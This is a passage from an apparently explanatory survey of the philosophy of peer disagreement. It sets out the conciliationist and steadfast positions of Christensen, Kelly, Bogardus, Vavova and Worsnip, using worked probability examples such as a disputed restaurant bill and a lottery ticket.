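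Elga is more hesitant about sums as simple as 1+1=2. Your opinion that 1+1=2 is so closely tied to your basic reasoning that there may be no fact about what you would believe if you set it aside, and then his formula gives no definite result. Christensen thinks his own explanation covers such cases well, because a friend is much more likely to be playing a prank with a straight face than to disagree soberly and sincerely about elementary arithmetic.

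Christensen notes that neither Frances nor Fumerton was trying to defend Independence, and that Fumerton seems to reject something like it. You can accept their explanation of these cases whether or not you accept Independence. So the explanation removes an objection to Independence but gives it little support.

### How much personal information is worth

Personal information helps little at an ordinary dinner, because the disagreement probably comes from an everyday slip. One might suspect that this information helps in Careful Checking only because you are so confident in your answer of $43, which would mean that you are relying on the disputed reasoning after all.

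Christensen answers that repeated checking makes everyday slips an implausible cause of the disagreement. That leaves exotic causes, which you can rule out more confidently in your own case than in the other person's.

Suppose, for illustration, you estimate that an unusual cause, such as drink, a joke or a mental breakdown, makes your friend announce a wrong answer at 0.1% of dinners. You can rule out most such causes in your own case, so you put the chance at 0.005%, one-twentieth as high. Each of you also makes ordinary slips, independently of the other, at a rate that depends on how carefully you work.

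If you and your friend each do the sum once in your head, you might both slip 3% of the time. Over 100,000 dinners, your friend would give about 3,100 wrong answers, 3,000 from slips and 100 from exotic causes. You would give about 3,005, because your personal information rules out nearly all the exotic causes on your side. So when you disagree and one of you is right, the chance that it is you is about 51%, only one percentage point better than even. Christensen accepts that you may favour your own answer a tiny bit, even at an ordinary dinner.

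Suppose you both check so carefully that each of you makes an undetected slip only once in a million dinners. Over ten million dinners, your friend would give about 10,010 wrong answers, all but ten of them from exotic causes. You would give about 510. So when you disagree, you are about 95% likely to be right. The table includes two levels of care between these extremes.

| Chance that each of you slips | Your chance of being wrong before you hear her answer | Your chance of being right once she disagrees |
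|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 0.105% | 66% |
| 0.01% | 0.015% | 88% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0051% | 95% |

Personal information starts to matter a good deal once slips are about as rare as exotic causes. Fumerton describes a similar progression. If he adds a column of figures, checks it once and gets 5,432, and an equally reliable person gets 5,433, his justification for believing the sum is weakened and probably lost. Once he has added the column very carefully five or six times, the disagreement starts to resemble the one about 2+2=4, and he will be unmoved.

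On these figures, the disagreement should lower your confidence somewhat. Your chance of being wrong was about 1 in 20,000 before your friend spoke, and it is about 1 in 20 after she disagrees, roughly a thousand times higher. A disagreement between two such careful people shows that something very unlikely has happened, and it could have happened to you. You still hold firm in the sense that you think $43 is far more likely than $45. But though it might have been reasonable to stake $10,000 to win $1 on your answer before she spoke, it would be foolish to do so now.

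Checking again won't help much. Even if neither of you made ordinary slips, you would be only about 95% likely to be right, because exotic causes are twenty times as likely on her side as on yours. If they were only twice as likely on her side, you would be about 67% likely to be right, however many times you had both used the calculator.

Much of your advantage may come from being able to rule out completely that you are joking or lying. Suppose jokes and lies make up four-fifths of the exotic causes on your friend's side. If you became certain that she was serious, the remaining exotic causes would be only four times as likely for her as for you, and your chance of being right would fall from 95% to about 80%. Frances sets aside the possibility of a joke, so his verdict has to depend on how much better he knows his own alertness and sobriety than the other person's.

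If you could learn everything your friend knows about her own condition, and it was just as reassuring as what you know about yours, you would have no advantage and should be 50% confident in your answer. Her word isn't enough, because she would probably also tell you she was fine if she were joking or drunk. She can reason the same way about you. Since each of you has information the other lacks, you may each be 95% confident in your own answer, even though you can't both be right. This fits conciliationism well, since neither of you gives your own answer extra weight merely because it is yours.

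Like Lackey's view, the argument offers little help with controversial questions. Christensen observes that people almost never disagree about whether 2+2=4 or whether a friend is in front of them, and that this is closely connected with how confident they can be about such things. Suppose you and a peer each get three in ten questions wrong on some controversial subject, and you are as well informed about your own sobriety and sincerity as in Careful Checking. You will then be right in about 50.1% of your disagreements. Frances doubts that people form many of their philosophical beliefs by methods as reliable as careful long division.

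Machuca (2024) goes further, arguing that in real-life disputes our information about ourselves and our opponents is limited or inaccurate, so personal information can rarely break the tie in our favour. This objection is weaker against Careful Checking, since people can usually tell whether they are joking or have been drinking. It is more serious where the likely cause of error is bias or wishful thinking, because these rarely come with symptoms like dizziness or moving patterns on the wall. You may then have no good reason to think that you are less likely than your opponent to be affected by them.

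## The view that your reasoning on the question itself may count

Christensen and Elga explain how you can dismiss your friend's answer of $450 without relying on your own view of what the share could be. Some philosophers think you may rely on that view. A share can't be larger than the whole bill, and they think you may count this against your friend even though it is exactly what she disputes.

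### Sosa and the Moore-like position

Ernest Sosa takes this view of a case much like Careful Checking. In a passage that Christensen quotes, Sosa says he is in a "Moore-like position", because he has to say that if the other person's procedure led to that result, something must be wrong with the procedure. G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world by holding up his hands. He was surer that he had hands than he was of the premises of any sceptical argument, so he concluded that some premise was false. Sosa likewise starts from the answer he is sure of and infers a fault in the other person. He admits that he has no independent reason to think less of his opponent.

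Christensen replies that in Careful Checking you do have such a reason, because you know your own condition better than your friend's. But that reason applies to any answer that differs from yours, so it can't explain why, after a quick sum in your head, you would demote her over $450 and not over $45. Most people would say that $450 can't be right, so she must have made a mistake, and this fits Sosa's description. Christensen thinks you may dismiss her answer because you used a very reliable check, while on Sosa's approach the justification is what the check showed.

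With the previous section's invented figures for careful checkers, knowing your own condition leaves you about 95% confident. If your sums also count in your favour, you might keep nearly all the confidence you had before your friend spoke.

But you can't be entitled to demote everyone who contradicts you. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, imagines that you add up a list of whole numbers and get 50, while a friend gets 400*e*. No sum of whole numbers could equal 400*e*, because *e* (about 2.718) can't be written as a fraction. So you know that the friend has made a mistake, and there seems to be no reason to defer to him. Weatherson, who rejects the equal weight view, points out that its defenders can't disregard everyone they think mistaken, because then the view would never apply. Opponents of Independence have a similar problem with the friend who says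 $45.

### Kelly's two views

In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), Kelly held that what you may believe typically depends on who has in fact judged the evidence correctly. Before two peers look at the evidence, nothing favours either of them. Once they disagree, at least one has misjudged it, and how well someone has judged the evidence bears on whether to trust their verdict. You can think that your peer is as good a judge as you in general but did worse this time, just as one of two equally good chess players can win a particular game. If you did in fact judge the evidence better, you may keep your opinion. Elga named this the right reasons view. A character in Weatherson's paper remarks that the view is merely that the rational person believes what the rational person believes.

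Kelly also argued that your peer's opinion may add nothing to evidence you already have. When she lists her reasons for believing something, she won't include the fact that she believes it. If you have already weighed all her reasons, counting her belief as a further reason looks like counting the same evidence twice. Similarly, an insurer considers a driver's age because teenagers tend to drive recklessly, but it could ignore a teenager's age if it knew exactly how recklessly he drove. Kelly did not think this argument decisive.

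If the shares really are $43, the right reasons view lets you dismiss your friend's answer of $450, but it also lets you dismiss $45 for the same reason. If you made the mistake, it requires you to adopt her answer, even though nothing at the table indicates that you were wrong. So the view supports the verdict everyone wants about $450 without explaining why $45 is different. However, Kelly was mostly discussing history and philosophy, and he suspected that beliefs like 2+2=4, which don't rest on supporting reasons, would need a very different treatment.

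Kelly had changed his mind by 2010, and the case of a mathematician illustrates why. You prove a famous conjecture and become practically certain that it is true. A colleague examines the proof carefully and tells you it is unsound. A second, third and fourth colleague independently say the same, and eventually so does every other mathematician. The proof is in fact correct, and you recognised that it was, but it would still be unreasonable to remain practically certain. The first colleague's opinion should already have moved you a little, because if you could ignore it completely, you could ignore each of the others in turn. So even when your peer has made the mistake, you can't treat that as certain.

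On Kelly's new view, the total evidence view, what you should believe depends on both the first-order evidence and the opinions people have formed about it, and neither always outweighs the other. Suppose the evidence supports your credence of 0.2 in some hypothesis, but your peer has misjudged the evidence and has a credence of 0.8. The equal weight view, as Kelly understands it, moves you both to 0.5 no matter what the evidence supports. Kelly thinks you should both end up between 0.2 and 0.5. He also imagines two people whose evidence supports 0.3 but who misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. If they only had to split the difference, they could make a credence of 0.8 reasonable just by telling each other their credences.

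Christensen replies that the two people at 0.8 have responded properly to each other but are still making their original mistakes, so a conciliationist needn't call their new opinion rational. As for the pair at 0.2 and 0.8, he agrees with Kelly that an onlooker should end up below 0.5 after seeing that the evidence supports 0.2 and that one competent judge agrees and another doesn't. But you are one of the two judges, and your own opinion can't serve as a check on itself. Reflecting that you got $43 gives you no new reason to be confident in that answer, whereas hearing $43 from a friend would. So your opinion doesn't offset your peer's. Kelly's argument about double counting relied on much the same observation. The reply shows that conciliationists can give the original evidence proper weight, but it doesn't prove that you should end up at exactly 0.5.

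Kelly also answers Elga's horse-race argument that frequent disagreement alone can't show that you are the better judge. He agrees that you shouldn't favour yourself by a fixed amount each time, but he thinks you can still learn from disagreements that someone is not your peer. A fellow student might impress you at the first meeting of a seminar, then spend the rest of the term disagreeing with you, offering arguments and replies to objections that seem weak to you. You may reasonably stop regarding him as a peer if his arguments really were poor, but not if you were too dogmatic to appreciate them. Kelly grants that it may be very hard to tell which.

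### What the total evidence view says about $450

Kelly says that with enough peers, their opinions almost completely outweigh the original evidence, but only if they formed those opinions independently. He quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths (roughly, between truths of meaning and truths of fact), while most of those who studied at Harvard rejected it. A student who believes something because a teacher does adds no evidence beyond the teacher's opinion.

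The $450 answer is at the opposite extreme. You know the whole bill is less than $450, so Kelly thinks it would be completely unreasonable to give that answer any significant credence, and a single friend's opinion makes almost no difference.

This explanation is simple but incomplete. Given the total and the number of diners, each share must be $43, which rules out $45 as conclusively as $450. If the strength of your evidence depends on how strongly the figures support an answer, you should be able to dismiss both. The two cases differ in how easily a person can tell what the figures support.

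Kelly accepts that it is far from clear how to think about evidence in cases of calculation. In one example, someone calls out ten three-digit numbers while you and a peer keep running totals in your heads. You get 5,863 and your peer gets 5,883. Neither of you remembers the numbers, so you have only the two answers to go on and should give them equal weight. If you then went through a written list of the numbers together and still disagreed, Kelly thinks the one who was adding correctly could be relatively confident.

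The restaurant bill falls between these cases, because you can still look at it but have probably forgotten most of the steps that got you to $43. Kelly could therefore say that you have little more than your own answer to set against your friend's $45. Comparing $450 with the total, however, is so simple that you can keep the whole comparison in mind while she speaks. That would explain the difference between the $45 and $450 cases, but the explanation then depends on how you grasp the evidence as well as on how strong it is.

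### Truths that you just see

Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, bases his whole explanation on a difference of this kind. He accepts the equal weight view and wants to defend it against the $450 case, but he finds Christensen's and Elga's explanations unsatisfactory.

Bogardus distinguishes between knowing something from a report and just seeing that it is true. A forest ranger who sees smoke above the trees knows from a kind of report that the forest floor is on fire. But you just see, in a metaphorical sense, that 2+2=4 and that no prime minister is a prime number. Bogardus calls this knowledge from direct acquaintance. Your answer of $43 is a report, because you got it through a complicated calculation that relies heavily on memory. If you think your friend's faculties are as reliable as yours, you should give her report the same weight as your own, as you would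 with two equally reliable thermometers. But you just see that the share isn't $450, so your evidence is the fact itself and not merely your impression that it is so.

Bogardus imagines how a sensible person would reason about a friend, Jones, who denies something that she herself just sees:

1. Either Jones just sees it too, or she doesn't.
2. If she doesn't, I have evidence that she lacks.
3. If she does, perhaps we don't really disagree. She may be lying or have misspoken, or I may have misunderstood her.
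4. If she sees that it is true and still believes that it is false, her mind is malfunctioning, so she isn't as reliable as I am on this question.

The equal weight view applies only when two people really disagree about the same evidence and you think they are equally reliable. Whichever possibility is correct, you have reason to think at least one of these conditions fails, so the view doesn't require you to take the $450 answer seriously.

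Bogardus has another example, in which both people use the same method. A neuroscientist connects your brain and your powers of introspection to Jones's, so that the two of you regularly have the same bodily sensations and are equally good at identifying them, usually right but sometimes wrong. She gives you both a complicated mixture of fleeting pains, itches and tickles and asks whether you are in pain. If you notice something that might have been a pain or just an oppressive itch, and Jones disagrees with you about it, you should give her opinion as much weight as your own. But suppose you feel excruciating pain, as though you had stepped in a bear trap, and Jones reports no pain. Bogardus thinks it obvious that you should go on believing you are in pain, however good Jones's record is and however insane she finds your answer.

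He is surely right about that, but the pain case is a poor model for the disagreement about the bill. You feel your own pain, while Jones feels at most a copy of it. If she feels nothing, the connection has probably failed. She then lacks evidence that you have, and any conciliationist can accept that as a reason to discount her report. It is also hard to see how you could be wrong when you seem to be in excruciating pain, whereas an answer to a question in arithmetic can seem obvious and still be false. Bogardus claims that in some cases of rational intuition, as in some cases of introspection, there is no gap between appearance and reality. Even if that is true of 2+2=4, you need to know which other cases are like it.

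### Seeing and seeming to see

Christensen's two savants show how hard this can be to know. One "sees" that a number is prime, the other "sees" that it isn't, and Christensen thinks both should lose confidence. Yet each could follow Bogardus's argument, starting from "I just see it", and conclude that the other lacks evidence, is insincere or is malfunctioning. At least one of them would be starting from a false premise, because she doesn't see what she thinks she sees.

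Bogardus could say that savants don't just see whether a number is prime, since an unconscious process in the brain produces the answer. But then getting an answer this way can feel exactly like seeing it, and you need some way to know that your certainty about $450 doesn't come from such a process. Or he could say that one of the savants really does see the answer. She could then dismiss a peer with an equally good record, though her own experience would have been much the same if she had been wrong. Ordinary people make such mistakes too. Fumerton, for example, was once sure that switching doors in the game show made no difference.

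In another of Christensen's cases, 17 expert calculators disagree with you. Suppose you get $43, and each of them, working alone, gets $45. If each expert gets one sum in a hundred wrong, the chance that all 17 are wrong is less than one in a billion billion billion. You should conclude that you made a mistake, even if you didn't. On the right reasons view, you could ignore them all as long as your sum was correct, which is hard to believe. Kelly's later view avoids this result because 17 independent opinions can outweigh your evidence. Bogardus also avoids it because he treats your answer of $43 as a report.

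Now suppose that all 17 say $450. Bogardus holds that when an answer is obviously false, you may go on believing that it is wrong "come what may". But with so many experts against you, you might well have misread the bill. You would still see that a share can't be larger than the total, but you would have reason to doubt what the total was, since you know it only from reading the bill. Bogardus stipulates that everyone knows the total. At a real table, you can't take that for granted, so you just see less than he says, namely that if you have read the bill correctly, the share isn't $450.

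Kelly has the best reply to the worry that you can't tell seeing what your evidence supports from only seeming to see it. He grants that the two may feel exactly alike, and that nothing alerts you when you misjudge the evidence, but he denies that they therefore justify you equally. If you hold a belief because you recognise that your evidence supports it, you are justified in thinking that it does, since otherwise you couldn't have recognised it. A peer who misjudges the same evidence only takes it to support her view. So you can be better justified than she is in trusting your own judgment, even if she feels just as sure. Anyone who denies this has to say that reasoning well gives you no more justification for thinking you have reasoned well than reasoning badly would have.

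Kelly adds that you don't always need further evidence to recognise what your evidence supports. Your total evidence supports the belief that the sun is larger than the moon, and you can recognise that it does, even though there is no evidence left over to check this against. You also don't need to be able to convince the other person. If you did, a sceptic who denied that anything was evidence for anything else could deprive you of all your evidence by refusing to be persuaded.

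This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that people who feel equally sure must be equally justified. It is less useful to someone at the table who wants to know whether she sees the truth or only seems to. Advice to hold firm if she really sees it doesn't help much if she would think she saw it either way. Kelly thinks that people who judge the evidence correctly must still allow for the possibility that they haven't. How much they should allow for it seems to depend on how often people are wrong when something of that kind looks plain to them. Conciliationists already use such error rates to explain why you may dismiss an answer of $450 but not one of $45. So at the restaurant, it makes little practical difference whether you say you saw the truth or used a very reliable method.

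Letting your reasoning on the question itself count makes more difference in philosophy, because nobody knows how often philosophical insights are correct. Critics say that the equal weight view defeats itself, since capable philosophers reject it and its defenders would have to give those philosophers' opinions equal weight. Bogardus answers that, with enough reflection, you can just see that the view is true, although this is less obvious than the fact that a share of the bill isn't $450. He thinks its capable opponents have failed to see this, so its defenders needn't give their opinions equal weight. Kelly, one of those opponents, agrees that certain cases can make the view seem almost trivially true, but after thinking about it at length, he believes it is false.

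## The view that confidence is the wrong thing to look at

Lackey allows you to hold firm when your justified confidence is high enough and you have the right personal information. Vavova thinks justified confidence is the wrong place to start. She argues against what she calls the Intuitive Thought, the idea that the more rationally confident you are in an opinion, the less you must revise it when someone disagrees. Her "rational confidence" is much the same as Lackey's "justified confidence".

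The idea is attractive because it seems to fit the restaurant cases. You are more confident that your share isn't $385 than that it is exactly $43, and $385 is the answer you may dismiss. To show that the idea is false, Vavova changes how good the diners are at arithmetic.

### BadMath and SuperMath

In the BadMath case, you are bad at arithmetic, especially percentages, and anxiety about undertipping makes you even worse when you work out a tip. You calculate that everyone owes $43, and your friend says $385. You weren't justified in being very confident in $43, but Vavova thinks you should keep whatever confidence you had. She thinks this holds even if your friend is a mathematical genius with no worries about tipping, because the friend is still more likely to be joking or drunk than right.

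In SuperMath, you and your friend are both superb at percentages, eat out a lot and hardly ever get a bill wrong. You say $43 and she says $44. You were entitled to far more confidence than an ordinary diner, but you are both still fallible, and her answer doesn't suggest that she is joking or drunk. So you have to lower your confidence, just as an ordinary diner would, and by more, because someone who is right 95% of the time and someone who is right 99.9% of the time should both end up near 50% after disagreeing with an equal.

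In *Rational Humility and Other Epistemic Killjoys*, an earlier and fuller version of the argument, Vavova (2010) concludes that high rational confidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for dismissing a disagreement.

An obvious reply about BadMath is that even a nervous diner who can't do percentages is highly confident that nobody owes hundreds of dollars, and $385 conflicts with that belief. Vavova accepts that this confidence matters, but says it rests on other things the diner knows. She says a version of the Intuitive Thought that accounted for them all would be long, convoluted and unhelpful.

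Her point is easier to see if the dinner is in a country whose currency you don't know. You get 4,300 and your friend the genius gets 38,500. You haven't compared either figure with the total, and you have no idea what a meal there costs. You are as unsure of 4,300 as you were of $43, and the gap between the answers is about as wide, but now you should defer to your friend. The only difference is that you no longer know which answers are believable.

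These cases refute the Intuitive Thought as stated, but they do less damage to Lackey's view, which Vavova notes is qualified in ways that avoid some counterexamples. Lackey could say that you should revise your opinion in SuperMath because even sober, alert experts sometimes slip, so personal information can't rule out a mistake. She could also say that BadMath depends on your confidence that no share is that large. Even so, knowing how confident someone was entitled to be in an opinion isn't enough to tell you how far she should revise it.

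### Expected and unexpected disagreement

Vavova's own account starts with an urn of 100 marbles, some white and some black. You draw one at random and it is black. Your conclusion should depend on what you believed beforehand. If a trusted source had told you that all the marbles were white, you should be shocked, and you have to give up that belief however confident you were. If you thought that 97 were white, a variant from Vavova's thesis, you should be somewhat surprised and a little less sure of the number. If you thought that half were white, you have no reason to be surprised and hardly any to change your mind.

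She then replaces the marbles with 100 peers. You telephone one at random and ask about a claim you believe. If you had read in a reputable survey that all 100 agreed with you, a single dissenter would show that the survey was wrong. If you had read that 97 agreed, you would need to reach four dissenters to be sure the survey was wrong.

Vavova connects how many peers disagree with you to whether you are right by distinguishing clear from murky evidence. When evidence is clear, people can easily tell what it supports, so you can be confident in your conclusion and should expect your peers to share it. When it is murky, you should be less confident and expect more disagreement. If more peers disagree than you expected, the evidence was probably murkier than you thought, so you should become less sure of your conclusion.

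Disagreement can therefore matter more when you have good reason to be confident. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. If each is right 99% of the time, they will disagree on only about 2% of questions, but each disagreement should lower their confidence in that answer from 99% to 50%. If each is right only 60% of the time, they will disagree on 48% of questions, and their confidence should fall only from 60% to 50%.

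Vavova uses this to answer the worry that conciliationism leads to general scepticism. To judge whether the death penalty deters crime, people may have to work through many charts and graphs, and their politics may bias them. It is even harder to judge whether the death penalty is just, because people can't easily agree even on what counts as evidence or who the experts are. Someone who appreciates these difficulties will hold her opinion only weakly and will expect peers to disagree. When one does, she learns nothing new and can keep her opinion. In her thesis, Vavova sums this up as "No News Is Good News". People who are too confident about such questions still have to revise their opinions, and Vavova thinks most of us are too confident.

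She goes slightly too far in saying that someone suitably humble needn't revise at all. In the example with 60% reliability, disagreement was almost as likely as agreement, but each person's credence should still fall by ten percentage points. If they had agreed, it should have risen to about 69%. Whenever agreement would make you more confident, disagreement must make you less confident. Expecting disagreement makes it less informative, but you learn nothing from a dissenter only if you have already taken her opinion into account, for example because you know that exactly 50 of your 100 peers disagree and have adjusted for all of them.

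### Why you may still dismiss $385

If you learn more from surprising disagreements, you should learn a great deal from an answer of $385, which is far more surprising than $44. Vavova raises this difficulty and replies that you have expectations about what kind of disagreement will occur, as well as whether one will. You know that peers who split a bill sometimes differ by a dollar or two, but almost never by hundreds. You would have said beforehand that a friend who gave such an answer was probably joking, lying or drunk. When your friend gives it, you learn something surprising about her and very little about your own sum. An answer of $44 can't be explained this way, so you have to take seriously the possibility that you are wrong.

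Vavova compares the $385 answer to a *New York Times* article about Bat Boy, a creature from the tabloid *Weekly World News*. If you saw the article, you would suppose that it was April Fools' Day or that the staff were playing a prank. You could still consider the *Times* reliable, because you had always expected its reports to be plausible as well as true.

This explanation is incomplete, because you could also dismiss her answer if she had only misplaced a decimal point. Before dinner you would have expected to make that mistake as often as she does. You may expect peers to rarely differ by hundreds of dollars, but you can't infer from that which of them is wrong when they do. Vavova adds that you know more about yourself than about her, such as that you didn't take acid in the restaurant bathroom, but you could still have misplaced a decimal point.

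You can tell that the mistake is your friend's because you know roughly what dinner costs. You knew before you sat down that shares at this kind of restaurant come to tens of dollars, so Vavova can include this among your expectations. It also explains why you should defer to your friend when the currency is unfamiliar. But the expectation concerns the size of the share as well as your friend. Anyone who accepts Independence has to say whether you may use it, since you and your friend are disputing the size of the share.

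### The lottery ticket

Disagreement destroys a justified confidence even more dramatically in Christensen's lottery case. You add up the numbers on your friend's ticket and find no match, but she gets the winning total. We can see how this happens by counting tickets. Suppose one ticket in a million wins, each of you gets 1% of such sums wrong, and a wrong total is equally likely to be any of a million numbers.

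If you and your friend check a hundred billion tickets in this way, about 100,000 of them will be winners. You add up 1,000 of these wrongly and find no match, but your friend adds up 990 of those 1,000 correctly. She therefore recognises 990 winning tickets that you miss.

Nearly all the other tickets are losers. Your friend gets the sum wrong on about a billion of them, and one in a million of her mistakes produces the winning number, so she takes about 1,000 losing tickets for winners. You find no match on nearly all of these. There are then 1,990 tickets on which she announces a win and you find none, and 990 of them have won. The chance that she has won is therefore 49.7%.

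Before she spoke, you had excellent reason to think that she had lost. The chance of a win was one in a million, and your own sum reduced it to one in a hundred million. Her announcement raises it to about one in two. If you hadn't added the numbers yourself, her announcement would have raised the chance to 99%, because 99 of every 100 wins she would announce would be real.

The long odds don't justify keeping your opinion, because they count equally against both explanations of the disagreement. The exact error rate also makes little difference, as long as it is the same for both of you. If each of you got one sum in ten wrong, the chance that she had won would still be about 47%.

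A huge gap in credence doesn't by itself make a disagreement extreme. After you have each done the sum, but before you compare results, your credence that the ticket has won should be 0.00000001 and hers should be 0.99. Yet this is an ordinary disagreement, in which two people have done the same sum and one of them has made a mistake. In the restaurant, by contrast, you may dismiss an answer of $450 even if you are only moderately confident in $43.

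The result depends heavily on your friend's sincerity. Christensen says you should change your mind insofar as you can discount the possibility of a joke, and here that takes strong evidence. If she would announce a win as a joke on just one losing ticket in 10,000, the hundred billion tickets would produce ten million joke announcements, and the chance that she had really won would be only about one in 10,000. Before taking her seriously, you would want to see her do something that jokers almost never do, such as hand in her notice.

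Wishful thinking would have a similar effect. Suppose she looked at the winning number before adding, and one in a thousand of her mistakes matched it. She would then make about a million mistaken announcements, and the chance of a win would be about one in 1,000. So the same gap in credence can be a good reason to change your mind or hardly any reason, depending on what else could have made her say she had won.

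Christensen thinks confidence still matters when you know little about how the other person reasoned. If you are highly confident, you have typically used a very reliable method. Two people who apply such a method to the same evidence rarely disagree, so someone who disagrees with you has probably reasoned in some other way. Your confidence is therefore a reason to give her opinion less weight, at least if people who feel so sure are usually right. That reason disappears once you learn that she used the same method, and in the lottery case you know this from the start.

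### Net resilience

The diner in Vavova's example has known Smith for years, but people often disagree with someone they have just met. Worsnip's measure is meant to cover both situations by comparing how firmly you have established your own reliability with how firmly you have established the other person's.

This view relies on the idea of doxastic resilience, which is how strongly a credence resists change. Donskov (2026) points out in *Doxastic resilience* that new evidence can make a credence more resilient while leaving the credence itself the same. You might think that a colleague and a stranger are each right about train times 90% of the time, the colleague because you have travelled with him for ten years and the stranger because he seems sensible. One wrong answer should hardly affect your opinion of the colleague, but it should make you reconsider your opinion of the stranger.

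Worsnip is concerned with the resilience of your estimates of reliability, which can differ from the resilience of your credence in the disputed claim. Suppose someone hides a $100 note in one of her fists. Your credence that it is in her left hand should be 0.5, and a small clue could change that. But you can be very sure that 0.5 is the right credence given your evidence. Being reliable, in Worsnip's sense, means tending to form credences close to the ones your evidence supports.

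Net resilience is how much more resilient your estimate of your own reliability is than your estimate of the other person's. It is nearly always positive, because people usually know their own record better than anyone else's. Worsnip distinguishes it from doubt about whether the two of you are equals. If you and a stranger both try a new game, you may have no idea who is better, but you know equally little about both of you, so your net resilience is zero.

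Worsnip's example of high net resilience is David, the acquaintance who believes in disguised lizards. You have just met David at a philosophy conference, and you think you are both about as reliable as the average philosopher. He is as sure that the lizards exist as you are that they don't. A strict equal weight rule would require you to raise your credence that they exist to 0.5, which Worsnip thinks is plainly wrong.

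Worsnip answers the objection that it is circular to decide that David is unreliable because he is wrong about the lizards, and then to ignore what he says about them because he is unreliable. He replies that you have two opinions that no longer fit together, that there are no such lizards and that David is reliable, and you can restore the fit by revising either. Giving up your trust in David because of what you think about lizards is no more circular than changing your mind about lizards because you trust David. You should revise whichever opinion has less support, which here is your trust in David, since it rests on a little conversation about the weather and the conference programme.

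In an ordinary disagreement over a restaurant bill, by contrast, your trust in your friend's arithmetic is well supported, so you should become less confident in your answer. Worsnip thinks most disagreements fall between these two cases, and that you should usually lower both your credence and your estimate of the other person.

Worsnip's account fills a gap in Vavova's. She explains why a surprising answer can be evidence about the person who gives it, but says little about how your opinion of that person should depend on how well you know them. Worsnip can also explain the lottery ticket, which he reads as an unusual case where your evidence is very strong but your net resilience is low.

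He expects net resilience to be high when a friend denies an elementary sum, because of your personal information. If you couldn't rule out a fit of madness in yourself any better than in your friend, he thinks you should revise substantially, however obvious the sum seems. He concludes that moderate conciliationists and moderate steadfast writers could both accept his view.

### Whether net resilience matters in a single disagreement

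Worsnip developed his account partly in answer to Roger White. White's *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) considers what follows if you treat your own and other people's beliefs as readings from more or less reliable instruments. It then seems you can't trust your own conviction over someone else's without a prior reason to think you are more reliable. As Worsnip reports, White agrees that a disagreement should lower your estimate of someone's reliability if you know it less well than your own. But White denies that this lets you keep any more of your credence in the disputed claim.

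Worsnip finds the result bizarre, because you would think you were more reliable than David about such things and yet be no more confident that the lizards don't exist than that they do. He replies to White, as he does on Lackey's behalf, that you should have allowed in advance for what a disagreement would teach you about the other person. In his example, you are 99% sure that a coin is fair. You should then be at least 99% sure that if it lands heads 1,000 times in a row, this will be a huge coincidence. But if it did so, you would conclude that it was biased and that the result was no great coincidence.

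He is right that an event can change the assumptions you would have used to interpret it. But in the example he adapts from White, you are right 90% of the time and don't know whether the other person is right 85%, 90% or 95% of the time, and allowing for such a change makes no difference to your credence.

| Her reliability | Chance that you disagree | Your chance of being right if you disagree |
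|---|---|---|
| 85% | 22% | 61% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 95% | 14% | 32% |

Out of 3,000 yes-or-no questions, 1,000 at each of her three possible levels of reliability, you would disagree on 220, 180 and 140, or 540 in total. You would be right on 135, 90 and 45 of these, or 270, exactly half. Disagreement makes it more likely that she is the weaker judge, in which case you have a 61% chance of being right. This is offset by the possibility that she is the stronger judge, in which case you have a 68% chance of being wrong.

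Lowering your estimate of her reliability to 89.3% and then using the new figure to work out which of you is right would count the same disagreement against her twice. This would make you 52% confident in your own answer.

In *Disagreement, reliability, and resilience*, Pittard argues that following Worsnip's account would sometimes be clearly irrational. He finds that positive net resilience makes no difference to how much you should revise your confidence after a single disagreement, though it can matter over a series of them. With the figures above, if you disagreed on ten questions in a row, you should be about 60% confident in each of your answers, because that many disagreements would suggest that she was right only 85% of the time. This doesn't conflict with Elga's horse-race argument, because here you knew how reliable you were before the disagreements began.

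You can still dismiss what David says at once, but for a different reason. Even if you think you are both average philosophers, you may have good reason to think you are more reliable than he is about lizards. If what you know about your own state of mind makes it a thousand times less likely that you are deluded than that he is, you should be about 99.9% confident that he is the deluded one, just as Lackey could be about Edwin. This knowledge helps because it suggests that you are not deluded. If you knew a lot about yourself, but it showed only that you were as prone to delusions as anyone else, your estimate of your own reliability would be very firm but would give you no advantage over him.

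David could reason in the same way. Worsnip accepts that if David's net resilience is as high as yours, his view implies that David should be just as steadfast about the lizards. He says that David went wrong in what he believed before the conversation, and that a rational process can produce crazy results from crazy starting points. That is a fair defence of a rule about how to respond to disagreement, but the rule is only as good as people's estimates of their own reliability, and a deluded person may also be sure of his. Pittard thinks that estimates of reliability should determine how far people revise their beliefs, and that the dispute should be about which reasons may legitimately support those estimates.

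## Whether you can judge the other person while setting your own reasoning aside

Pittard thinks estimates of reliability should determine how far you revise a belief. If so, you need to know what you may base those estimates on. Independence rules out basing them on your own reasoning about the disputed question. Christensen thinks you can obey Independence and still dismiss your friend's answer of $450, because you compared that figure with the total and your friend probably didn't. Bogardus accepts the equal weight view but denies that this explanation obeys Independence.

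### Remembering your reasoning and relying on it

Bogardus asks how you know that you compared $450 with the total. Presumably you remember doing it, but then, he argues, you are remembering the reasoning you were supposed to set aside. You could instead infer that you made the comparison from the fact that you generally do, but you may have the same kind of evidence that your friend made it.

Christensen distinguishes between relying on facts about your reasoning and relying on the reasoning itself, and illustrates the difference with the example of Alicia. A source she trusts tells her that Karla has a May birthday if and only if Kayla doesn't, and that either Kayla has a May birthday or the twins Layla and Lola do. Alicia correctly concludes that Karla doesn't have a May birthday unless Layla does. She then learns that someone has slipped her a drug. People who take it feel clear-headed,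 but 30% of the conclusions they confidently draw about birthdays are wrong. Alicia should lower her credence in her conclusion from 0.99 to about 0.7. She shouldn't use the fact that it follows from what the source said to argue that the drug can't have affected her.

To do this, she has to remember that she was reasoning about birthdays. If the drug didn't affect reasoning about people whose names begin with K or L, she could stay confident, but only if she remembered the names. In both cases, she uses her memory of how she reasoned without assuming that she reasoned correctly.

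This is a good reply to Bogardus. If you had to ignore how you reached an answer, you couldn't treat a sum done once in your head differently from one you had checked on a calculator. Bogardus's own explanation also requires you to know whether you calculated an answer or just saw that it was true.

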